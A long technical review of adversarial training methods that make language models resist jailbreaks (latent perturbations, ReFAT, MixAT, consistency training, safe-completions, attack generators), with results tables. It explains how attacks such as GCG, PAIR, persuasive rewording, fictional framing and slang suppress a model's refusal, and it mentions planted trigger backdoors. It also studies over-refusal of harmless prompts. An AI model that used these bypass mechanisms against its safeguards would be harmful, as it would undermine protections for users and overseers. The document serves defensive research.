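Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the perturbations *targeted*, so that they push the model towards a specific harmful response. They perturbed four layers at once, along with the embeddings. The table gives success rates on Llama-3-8B, as judged by a language model. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's response for it.

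| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training only | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| With perturbed embeddings and activations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. The results for PAIR are better evidence that the perturbations help, because PAIR succeeded more often after refusal training and less often once the researchers added the perturbations. Even so, they found through manual testing that the model would answer a question about an improvised weapon when the question was presented as part of an interest in history.

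Sheshadri and colleagues report that their method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer processor-hours. The difference in processor-hours is closer to what a developer would save.

They also tried the method on five models with planted triggers for harmful behaviour, training on examples of harmful text but not on the triggers. In one model, a score for harmlessness with the trigger present rose from −10.1 to −4.3 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.5 when they also perturbed the activations. This is encouraging for dealing with failures that no search can find, although the developers needed a rough idea of the hidden behaviour.

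### Removing the signal for refusal

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, dispense with the search. They build on a finding by Arditi and others that refusals depend heavily on a single direction in a model's activations, the *refusal feature*. To find it, they subtract the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If r̂ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation for a new request, then

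h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

is the same activation with the refusal feature removed. If h = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). The method, ReFAT, removes the feature from harmful requests during part of the training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Nothing is missing when people use the finished model, which should by then have learned other ways to recognise harm.

The case for ReFAT is that many attacks seem to work by suppressing this feature. Successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten templates all shifted activations in roughly the opposite direction to the feature. When the researchers restored it to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because strengthening a refusal signal might produce refusals however the attack had worked.

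Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the feature is close to the worst possible perturbation, because in the last few layers it did more damage than nearly all of 99 random directions. But random changes are weak attacks, as the cat classifier example showed, so this comparison is little evidence for their claim.

The training results are stronger evidence. The table gives success rates for GCG and then PAIR on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three judges.

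| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1%, 29.9% | 63.5%, 69.7% | 61.4%, 38.4% |
| Refusal training only | 28.3%, 29.1% | 57.5%, 43.4% | 54.7%, 29.5% |
| CAT | 11.8%, 16.1% | 19.9%, 45.7% | 14.9%, 14.8% |
| ReFAT | 13.3%, 11.5% | 16.6%, 21.8% | 11.6%, 8.8% |

This comparison includes the control that R2D2's evaluation lacked, a model trained on the same refusals without any attack. CAT resisted GCG better than the control on all three models, but resisted PAIR slightly worse on Mistral. ReFAT beat the control in every case, and it adds only about half a forward pass per training step, while CAT adds ten forward and ten backward passes.

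The GCG suffixes that still worked against ReFAT often made the model reply in another language or in slang. The researchers had computed the refusal feature from requests in standard English, and they suggest using more varied requests. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) object that ReFAT treats every component of the feature as equally important. Their version removes only the components that differ most consistently between harmful and harmless requests.

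### Starting from a reworded request

*MixAT* (2025) combines prompt attacks with numerical perturbations. It uses a language model to rephrase a harmful request persuasively, with a method called PAP, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased request. The search therefore covers small regions around both the rewordings and the plain request.

The paper reports an unusually strict measure, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of its attacks succeeds. The table gives results on Zephyr 7B. The last column shows the share of requests the model answered in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

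| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rephrased requests only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Both, kept separate | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

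A model trained with CAT is still vulnerable to rewordings, and one trained on rephrased requests is still vulnerable to suffixes, so each fails on most requests if the attacker can try everything. Most of the improvement comes from training on both. Applying the perturbations to the rephrased requests, instead of keeping the two separate, lowers the worst-case rate by another 7.5 points. That is probably only three requests, since the rates all come in steps of 2.5 points. The clearer benefit of combining them is that the model answers far more harmless requests. Adding GCG prompts lowered the worst-case rate to 7.5%, but training took about eight times as much compute.

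MixAT's results on Llama-3-8B are less attractive because the trained model answered only 40% of XSTest, down from 98%. Success rates also may not be comparable across papers. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 7.5% of requests in this table but on 47.8% in Mazeika and colleagues' tests.

Latent training did badly in the same comparison. At least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests to a version of Zephyr trained this way. On Llama-3-8B, the rate was 40.0% for the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released and 67.5% for a copy that the MixAT team trained. Casper and colleagues had already found the method sensitive to the choice of layer and hard to configure, so the poor results may be due to the settings.

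### When should resistance transfer to real prompts?

The simplest argument for transfer is containment. Let A be the set of inputs that real attacks produce and B the set of perturbed inputs used in training. If B contains all of A, then

max_{a∈A} L(a) ≤ max_{b∈B} L(b),

so a model with a low loss everywhere in B is safe against every attack in A. It doesn't matter that B also contains impossible inputs. They make training harder, but they can't weaken the guarantee.

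In embedding space, however, B doesn't contain A, so containment can't explain why CAT works against GCG. Two token embeddings of average length that are at right angles to each other are about 1.4 average lengths apart, which is 5 to 28 times the limit in CAT. Replacing even one word can therefore take the prompt far outside B. GCG also adds about 20 new tokens, while CAT only perturbs those already in the request.

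A better explanation is that small perturbations and suffixes disturb the model's later computation in similar ways. Both leave the harmful request in place and suppress the model's reaction to it. Yu and colleagues' measurements support this, as does ReFAT's success without any search. It is also more plausible that perturbations cover the effects of real prompts when they are applied to activations rather than embeddings, since very different prompts can produce similar activations. Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs can't produce every possible internal state, so an adversary who can change internal states directly has more freedom than one limited to text.

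On this account, training against perturbations should work best when the attack leaves the request recognisably harmful. It should work less well when a rewording, a change of language or an innocent pretext keeps the model from detecting the harm, because there is then no reaction to suppress and training the model to withstand suppression doesn't help. CAT's trouble with PAP and ReFAT's trouble with slang and Italian fit this prediction. CAT's success against PAIR on Zephyr fits less well, so the account is at best incomplete.

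*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first mathematical explanation of the transfer. Fu and Wang study a linear transformer that predicts numbers from examples, much like the one in the proof about short suffixes, but with an added embedding step. They prove an upper bound on the model's error under a suffix attack, and this bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. The bound is also lower when the embedding matrix stretches all directions by similar amounts. They therefore add a penalty for uneven stretching to CAT, and report a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness on six real models.

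The penalty is a practical result, but the proof does not cover rewordings. In the model Fu and Wang analyse, an attack shifts the numbers in some of the examples, and nothing corresponds to making the same request in other words. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) still presents continuous training as the answer to the computation required to search for prompts, and MixAT's mixture as an improvement on it.

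An attacker who has a model's weights can feed perturbed embeddings straight into it. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the perturbation, this attack broke every model they had trained.

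## What should the model answer, and how is over-refusal avoided?

R2D2 and CAT both teach the model to answer every attack with the same short refusal. A developer can instead train the model to give a refusal written for that request, a safe response generated by the model itself, or help with the harmless part. This choice affects how the model declines, but none of these targets stops it from declining too often. The best-supported remedy for over-refusal is to also train on harmless prompts that look like attacks, but this only partly works.

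### Refusals and the cues behind them

A fixed refusal is easy to write, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the request. The model can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the attacks from the ordinary conversations in the training data. That feature might be harmful content, but also role-play, odd characters or, as with R2D2, the wording of a request as a command.

A refusal written for a specific request names what the model won't help with, so the model has to use the request's content to predict those words. But most refusals open in much the same way, so the model can still start a refusal based on the request's style alone and fill in the topic afterwards.

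Written refusals also become outdated, as Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. If the developer changes its guidelines, the old responses teach an abandoned policy. The responses may also have been written by an older, weaker model, and training on them can then make the new model worse.

Their alternative is to use the model's own refusal as the training target. They give the model the plain harmful request, record its refusal, and train it to give the same response when the request is disguised. This only works if the model already handles the plain request well. They built disguised requests from HarmBench and kept those where the model refused the plain version but answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model.

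The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The attack columns show the percentage of disguised harmful prompts that succeeded, and the other columns show the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

| Training target | ClearHarm attacks | WildGuardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
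| None (original model) | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Own response to the plain request | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| An older model's response | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Own response preferred to the harmful one | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Own activations on the plain request | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

The method in the last row has no text target. It trains the model so that its activations on the disguised prompt match those on the plain request. This caused few refusals on WildJailbreak but left about half of the ClearHarm attacks working.

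The evidence for training on the model's own responses is mixed. On Gemini, training on the older model's responses let more attacks through but caused fewer needless refusals. On Gemma 3 27B, it stopped more attacks but caused more needless refusals, with the model answering only 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 89.4% when trained on its own responses. Training on the model's own responses had a more consistent advantage in general knowledge, scoring 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on MMLU. The refusal figures are imprecise because they come from only 86 XSTest prompts and 105 WildJailbreak prompts.

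Irpan and colleagues did not try to prevent over-refusal. Every disguised prompt in their training data was paired with a refusal, so the rule "refuse anything in disguise" fitted the data perfectly. They expected adding suitable harmless prompts to fix this.

### Helping with the harmless part

For some requests, neither complying nor refusing is clearly right. A request for an encryption function, for example, could come from a security developer or from someone making ransomware. Mazeika and colleagues tried to exclude such requests from HarmBench, which is sensible for a test of attacks. But training a model only on clearly harmful requests doesn't teach it how much to say in response to ambiguous ones.

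Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle them. The model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers an alternative. The reward in reinforcement learning is

r = h · s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes pointing the user to something safer. Suppose a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, while safe general guidance scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The guidance earns six times the reward, and a fully harmful answer earns nothing. The formula has a weak spot, however. A complete answer that slightly breaks the rules, with h = 1 and s = 0.7, would earn 0.7 and beat the guidance, so much depends on how severely the judge scores small violations.

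OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe responses fell by a third. But automated grading found the new version slightly less safe on openly malicious requests.

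These are good results for ordinary use. But the test prompts came from ChatGPT traffic, not from a search for prompts that make the finished model fail, so the results don't show how well the method works in the worst case. An attacker could also try to collect the permitted general guidance piece by piece, which a flat refusal would make harder.

### The outer losses

Let x be an adversarial prompt, y the safe response and t the harmful one. The simplest choice is the safety loss itself, added up over the tokens of the safe response:

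L_safe = −ln p(y | x) = −Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Developers can add a penalty on the harmful response, such as R2D2's −ln(1 − p(t | x)) or CAT's ½ ln p(t | x).

Preference training combines the two aims. Irpan and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation*, whose loss is

L_pref = −ln σ(β · [ln (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) − ln (p(t | x) / p₀(t | x))]),

where p₀ is the original model, β is a setting and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Only the difference between the two terms matters, which can have odd results. If the safe response becomes half as likely and the harmful one a hundred times less likely, the bracket rises from 0 to ln 50 ≈ 3.9. With β = 0.5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model has become less likely to give the response it was supposed to learn.

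Reinforcement learning needs no fixed response. The model writes its own, a judge assigns a reward r, and training maximises

J = E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(p ‖ p₀), with KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ_y p(y | x) · ln (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)).

The KL term measures how far the new model's responses have moved from the original's, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Suppose the original model refused a harmless prompt 5% of the time. If we count only whether the model refuses, a rise to 6% gives a KL of about 0.001, and a rise to 80% gives about 1.9. On attacks, the penalty works against the change the developer wants, so it is most useful on harmless prompts.

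The other common safeguard is to include ordinary data in training. The developer adds −ln p(y′ | x′) to the loss, where x′ is a harmless request and y′ is a good answer to it. Both safeguards act directly only on the prompts the developer includes, so protection on other prompts depends on how well the model generalises.

### Why refusals spread

A small training step on an attack x also changes the refusal logit z on every other prompt x′. To a first approximation,

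Δz(x′) ≈ η · (1 − p(x)) · K(x′, x), with K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) · ∇z(x),

where p(x) is the refusal probability on the attack, η is the step size and the gradients are taken over the model's weights. K is large when the model processes the two prompts in similar ways. A worst-case prompt has a refusal probability near zero, so it pushes hardest towards refusal, and it pushes look-alikes along with it.

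*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to similarity between the model's representations of toxic prompts and of prompts that only seem toxic. Its remedy is contrastive training, which teaches the model to represent the two kinds differently. The training skips the shallowest layers, where it would barely change the similarity, and the deepest, where it could harm general ability.

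A simpler approach is to choose better harmless data. If every role-play prompt in the training set ends in a refusal, role-play alone is enough to predict one. If half of the role-play prompts are instead harmless and come with real answers, a model that relies only on role-play can do no better than chance on those prompts, with an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on the decision to refuse. To do better, it has to use the content of the request. Harmless prompts without role-play don't have this effect, because role-play would still predict refusal.

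*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) applies this idea to wording. The model may have learned to treat harmless phrases in harmful training prompts as signs of danger, so the method extracts those phrases and writes harmless requests around them. Training on 248 such requests reduced over-refusal more than training on about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. In one comparison on Llama 2, adding Alpaca made the model refuse far more harmless requests. Yu and colleagues used a light version of the same approach for ReFAT, adding 150 examples from XSTest to their 10,000 training requests.

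### Self-mined hardness

The experiment by Gupta and colleagues is the most informative on these choices because it varies the attacks and the harmless prompts separately. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt, scored its difficulty by the share that the judges found harmful, and kept only prompts for which some but not all responses were harmful. For each of these prompts, they picked one of the model's safe responses at random and used it as the target in every run.

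On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the "hardest half" of these prompts includes some that failed only about 10% of the time, and only a tenth of the usable prompts failed 60% of the time or more.

They then trained copies of the model on the hardest half or on a random half of the usable prompts. In the mixed versions, they alternated attacks with harmless prompts that were written like jailbreaks and paired with the model's own answers. Control runs used the same number of plain harmless prompts and no attacks. They repeated everything on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the table, "attacks" is the percentage of WildJailbreak test prompts that drew a harmful response, "look-alikes" is the percentage of jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused, and "plain" is the percentage of ordinary harmless prompts refused.

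| Training | 8B: attacks | 8B: look-alikes | 8B: plain | 3B: attacks | 3B: look-alikes | 3B: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Control, double length | 13.6 | 30.5 | 5.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 | 3.9 |
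| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

The control runs show that fine-tuning alone explains little of the over-refusal. On the 8B model, training on plain harmless prompts raised refusals of harmless look-alikes by 10 points, while training on the hardest attacks raised them by 61. But on the 3B model, the control training also cut successful attacks from 20.1% to 11.8%, so part of the apparent safety gain there didn't come from adversarial prompts.

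When the training data contained no look-alikes, training on either the hardest half of the attacks or a random half brought the attack success rate close to zero, with the random half very slightly better on the 3B model. When the data included look-alikes, the hardest half gave a lower attack success rate than the random half, by 2.8 points on the 8B model and 3.4 points on the 3B model. But it also made the models refuse more look-alikes, by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 points on the 3B model.

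Training on the hardest prompts may simply move the model further along the same trade-off between refusals and attack success, rather than improve that trade-off. On the 8B model, going from no training to the random mixed half adds about 2 points of refusals for each point of attack success removed. Going on to the hardest mixed half adds about 7 per point, and dropping the look-alikes adds about 12. For the 3B model, the figures are 3, 4 and 10. To find out whether hard prompts teach the model something that random failures don't, a researcher would have to vary the share of look-alikes and compare the two halves at equal refusal rates.

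The mixed models let more attacks through than the unmixed ones, so Gupta and colleagues go too far when they argue that the mixed models offer strictly better trade-offs. A developer worried about weapons could reasonably choose a different model than the developer of a creative writing tool.

A bigger problem with the main safety figure is that WildJailbreak supplied the training attacks, the look-alikes and the main test prompts, so the figure measures resistance to new examples of a familiar kind. On WildGuardMix, a different dataset, the original 8B model gave harmful responses to 3.2% of adversarial prompts, compared with 2.9% for the mixed version trained on the hardest half and 4.4% for the one trained on a random half. The first barely improved on the original and the second was worse, although the paper describes the mixed models as well below the original on all three of its safety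 tests. The 3B model did improve, from 6.5% to 1.8% and 3.8% respectively.

Both models are small and from the same family, and the same three classifiers chose the safe responses and graded the results. No run mixed hard attacks with plain harmless prompts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the harmless prompts' resemblance to jailbreaks.

### What plain harmless data misses

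Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, did use plain harmless prompts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against rewrites from an attacker model, starting with reinforcement learning on harmful requests alone. The reward was 0 for complying and

0.55 + 0.45 · (0.7 · r_q + 0.3 · r_p)

for refusing, where r_q scores the quality of the refusal and r_p how well it steers the user towards something constructive. Even the worst refusal earned 0.55. Nothing in this stage could teach the model when not to refuse, whereas some self-play methods penalise refusals of harmless prompts.

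With reinforcement learning, the model also learns very little from the attacks that succeed most often, because it almost never produces a refusal to reward. Supervised training doesn't have this problem. Let q be the probability of refusing, with logit z, and suppose a refusal gets a reward of 1 and any other response gets 0. The expected reward is then q, and its gradient with respect to z is q(1 − q), while the gradient of the supervised loss has magnitude 1 − q. For an attack that the model refuses 1% of the time, the supervised gradient is 100 times as large.

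After this stage, the model refused 48% of the rewritten requests that had previously worked. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many responses to each rewrite and kept the best refusal. If there was none, they used another model to write one. They fine-tuned on these refusals, refusals of the plain requests, and ordinary answers from Alpaca.

The finished model refused none of 100 new Alpaca prompts. But it refused many harmless XSTest prompts, mainly those involving fiction or role-play, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The shortcut explanation predicts this, because the attacker had learned to use fictional framings and the Alpaca answers did little to teach the model to tell harmless stories from harmful ones. The new Alpaca prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training data, so the 0% refusal rate is weak evidence about the harmless prompts the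 model is most likely to refuse.

### Is over-refusal the price of safety?

Within a single training method, greater robustness often seems to come with more refusals. The curve in Gupta and colleagues' results is one example, and *MixAT* reports that making latent adversarial training more robust noticeably reduced the number of XSTest prompts the model answered.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 finished models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts, and several hardly ever complied with harmful requests. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to create a website because it would feature debatable content. With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41, and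 the models differ in far more than their safety training. The audit therefore can't show that a developer could make a given model refuse less without also making it comply with more harmful requests. But among these models, a high refusal rate was not evidence of safety.

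## Does the model learn to resist only the generator it was trained on?

Often it does, at least in part. In one comparison, a model with 7 billion weights learned to block every test prompt from one attacker but still gave harmful responses to 72% of the prompts from another, although both attackers had succeeded almost every time before training. The problem seems to be worst when the training attacker generates repetitive prompts. But most of the evidence comes from small models and from researchers testing their own attackers, and one of the most striking results relies on a figure that is probably wrong.

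### What counts as overfitting to the generator

A model *overfits to the generator* when adversarial training greatly reduces the attack success rate of the generator that supplied the training prompts, but reduces it much less for a *held-out generator*, which the developer uses only for testing. The relative reduction is 1 − b/a, where a is a generator's success rate before training and b is its rate afterwards. If the training generator's rate falls from 80% to 4% and a held-out generator's rate falls from 80% to 60%, the relative reductions are 95% and 25%. A developer who tested only with the training generator would greatly overestimate the model's safety.

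Test results can also look too good for other reasons, which need different fixes. The model may have memorised the training prompts, in which case new prompts from the same generator will still get harmful responses. Samvelyan and colleagues ruled this out for their Llama 2 model by testing it on archives they had kept out of training. The search may also have missed failures that the same generator could find. Their search found such failures when they ran it again on the updated model. Or the model may have learned to give harmful responses that the judge misses, which a second judge or a human reader could catch.

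Overfitting to the generator is a separate problem from memorising prompts because running the same search for longer doesn't fix it. An attacker that only produces requests for poems won't reveal that fake error messages also work on the model, however long it runs. The two problems are harder to distinguish when an attacker's new prompts are nearly copies of its old ones.

### Why refusing on a surface cue lowers the loss

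Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 prompts that all ask for a poem about something harmful, and the harmless training data contains no poems. The model can learn to refuse all poems. Once it refuses these prompts 99% of the time, the 1,000 together give about as much training signal as ten prompts that it always answers. That leaves very little signal to teach the model what makes the requests harmful, and refusing poems doesn't help against an attack in prose.

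A more varied attacker makes the shortcut less effective. If only half of its prompts ask for poems, refusing poems still leaves a high loss on the other half. To reduce that loss, the model has to respond to something both halves share, which could be the harmful content.

Attackers with high success rates tend to produce similar prompts. Perez and colleagues saw this in 2022, and *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) also reports high success rates in Turkish and English but very similar prompts, even though the GFlowNet method was supposed to prevent this.

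The shortcut causes two kinds of error. The model refuses harmless prompts that contain the cue, and it answers harmful ones that don't. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested for the first kind in models that developers had fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. They describe the cause as a condition on the training data:

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z).

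Here x is a prompt, z is its label (attack or harmless), φ(x) is a surface feature such as a particular word, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Taken literally, this condition is too strong, because if the labels are right, a prompt's intent determines its label and no surface feature can reveal more about the label. For a model to learn a shortcut, a surface feature only needs to be nearly as informative as the intent and easier to learn.

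The clearest test varied the position of a question in the prompt. Injected instructions usually come late in the training prompts, so Li and colleagues put two harmless questions into one prompt and compared how often models refused each. A version of Llama-3 trained with a method called StruQ refused 6% of the general knowledge questions that came first and 90% of those that came second, while the original model refused 0.5% and 4%. A version of Mistral trained with another method, SecAlign, refused 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second.

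Their evidence on trigger words, meaning words typical of attacks, is weaker. The largest increase in rejections comes from LakeraGuard, which is a separate filter, not a fine-tuned model. It rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts with trigger words. When the researchers removed those words, it still rejected 47.7%, so something else about the prompts must explain most of the difference. The four fine-tuned models refused between 0% and 16% of the prompts with trigger words.

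These experiments show that safety training can teach a model to rely on cues, but not that the same model fails against attacks without those cues. Showing that would require testing the model on attacks from other generators.

### The Stable-GFlowNet comparison

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, ran such a test to evaluate a new attacker. An ordinary GFlowNet has to estimate Z, the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, and a poor estimate can make the attacker repeat itself. Their method, S-GFN, compares two prompts at a time and minimises

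(ln [π(x₁) / π(x₂)] − ln [R(x₁) / R(x₂)])²,

where π is the probability that the attacker writes a prompt and R is the prompt's reward. If the first prompt earns twice the reward of the second, the attacker should write it twice as often. Z cancels out, but the ideal attacker is the same as before. S-GFN also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise, and gives almost no reward to prompts that contain too many improbable words.

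The target was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba chat model. Each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts, and a prompt counted as successful if the judge, Llama Guard 3, gave the target's responses an average toxicity score above 0.5. The researchers also grouped similar successful prompts and counted each group as one attack. They then fine-tuned four copies of the target, each to refuse a different attacker's prompts, and tested each copy on every attacker's prompts.

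PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, GFN is the ordinary GFlowNet, and Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that another team trained. The last five columns show the percentage of prompts that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Attacker | Distinct attacks | Original model | Trained on GFN | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on S-GFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
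| PPO | 3 | 91.70 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GFN | 18 | 93.75 | 4.69 | 19.86 | 64.13 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.36 | 2.96 | 0.26 | 4.82 | 0.55 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.11 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| S-GFN | 134 | 92.55 | 22.53 | 56.25 | 83.24 | 0.75 |

PPO succeeded 91.7% of the time with only three distinct attacks, so its 1,024 prompts gave little more information than three would have.

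The model trained on Rainbow Teaming's prompts looks like a clear case of overfitting. Rainbow Teaming's success rate against it fell from 66.11% to 1.76% (a relative drop of 97%), while GFN's fell from 93.75% to 64.13% (32%) and S-GFN's from 92.55% to 83.24% (10%). The model trained on S-GFN's prompts did far better. GFN succeeded against it only 0.03% of the time, or one prompt across all three runs.

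The Rainbow Teaming result is much less convincing, because the 66.11% success rate may be wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Kwon and colleagues call the rate low and count 38 successful prompts out of 1,024, or 3.7%. The 33 distinct attacks in the table are consistent with 38 successes, whereas a rate of 66.11% would mean about 680. If 3.7% is right, training on Rainbow Teaming's prompts cut its success rate by about half, not by 97%.

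The lower figure may even remove the evidence of overfitting, because relative falls make weak attacks look easier to block. Suppose training halves the odds that any prompt succeeds. An attack that worked 4% of the time will then work about 2% of the time, a fall of 49%. One that worked 92% of the time will still work 85% of the time, a fall of only 7%. If Rainbow Teaming started at 3.7%, the training cut its odds of success by a factor of 2.2, S-GFN's by a factor of 2.5 and GFN's by a factor of 8.4. So the model's resistance to the training generator improved slightly less than its resistance to S-GFN, and much less than its resistance to GFN. (The GFN figure is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs.)

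The model trained on GFN's prompts provides better evidence. GFN and S-GFN were almost equally successful against the original model, but after this training GFN succeeded 4.69% of the time and S-GFN 22.53%. This is mild overfitting, because the training still cut S-GFN's success rate by three-quarters.

The result also depends heavily on which generator is held out. All four models blocked nearly all of PPO's prompts, though none had trained on them. A researcher who used PPO as the only held-out generator would have concluded that training on any of these attackers protects against new ones.

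### Variety or quantity?

In this experiment, the model trained on GFN's 18 distinct attacks resisted S-GFN much better than the models trained on Rainbow Teaming's 33 or Jailbreak-R1's 75. If a lack of variety causes overfitting, the models trained on more distinct attacks should have resisted S-GFN better.

The number of successful prompts fits the results better. In the run for which the paper gives counts, Rainbow Teaming had 38 successful prompts, Jailbreak-R1 had 79, GFN had 962 and S-GFN had 976. S-GFN's success rate against the models trained on these attackers' prompts fell in the same order, from 83% to 56%, 23% and 0.75%. The researchers copied the weaker attackers' prompts to get about 900 training prompts for each. If they copied only successful prompts, each Rainbow Teaming prompt appeared about 24 times. The model trained on them may have done badly simply because there were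 so few different prompts.

Four models are too few to answer this question, and similarity between the attackers could also explain the pattern. GFN and S-GFN started from the same language model and used similar rewards, and many of the paper's example prompts from both are requests for something humorous. Training on one would then help against the other.

The experiment also leaves out the most direct test of the mechanism, which would be to train a model on PPO's three distinct attacks and see which attacks it resists.

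### Active Attacks as a second test

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Active Attacks*. They train an attacker as a GFlowNet for a while, then fine-tune the target to refuse the prompts the attacker has found. Those prompts no longer earn a reward, so a fresh copy of the attacker has to search for different ones. After several rounds, they train a final attacker on the successful prompts from every round.

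They took 1,024 prompts from each attacker and fine-tuned separate copies of four small models to refuse them. The results for Mistral-7B are the most useful because all four reinforcement learning attackers succeeded at least 97% of the time against the original model. The table shows the percentage of each attacker's prompts that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Source of training prompts | REINFORCE | PPO with novelty bonus | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
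|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.45 | 99.97 | 98.60 | 97.98 |
| REINFORCE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 39.32 | 72.27 |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 30.05 | 72.17 |
| GFlowNet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.31 | 31.32 |
| Active Attacks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.94 |

Training on REINFORCE's prompts cut REINFORCE's success by 100%, GFlowNet's by 60% and Active Attacks' by 26%. The attackers started out almost equally strong, so a difference in strength can't explain this gap. In the paper's examples for another target, all six REINFORCE prompts are about how to get into a secure network, and most use identical words. A model could learn to refuse that question without learning much about other harmful requests.

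The narrow attackers can also make the averages misleading, because 1,024 prompts from such an attacker amount to roughly one test. On Gemma-3-4B, the model trained on GFlowNet's prompts blocked 66.67% of the prompts from PPO with the novelty bonus, with a standard deviation of 47.14 over three runs. This combination is only possible if the model blocked every prompt in two runs and none in the third. In one run, this attacker had failed almost completely against the original model too. So of the two runs in which the attacker worked, the training presumably stopped it completely in one and had no effect in the other.

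On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model trained on GFlowNet's prompts, while GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the model trained on Active Attacks' prompts. The paper's headline claim of a more than 400-fold gain is the ratio of these two rates. Because the ratio compares different attackers on different models, it doesn't mean that either the attacks or the defence became 400 times better.

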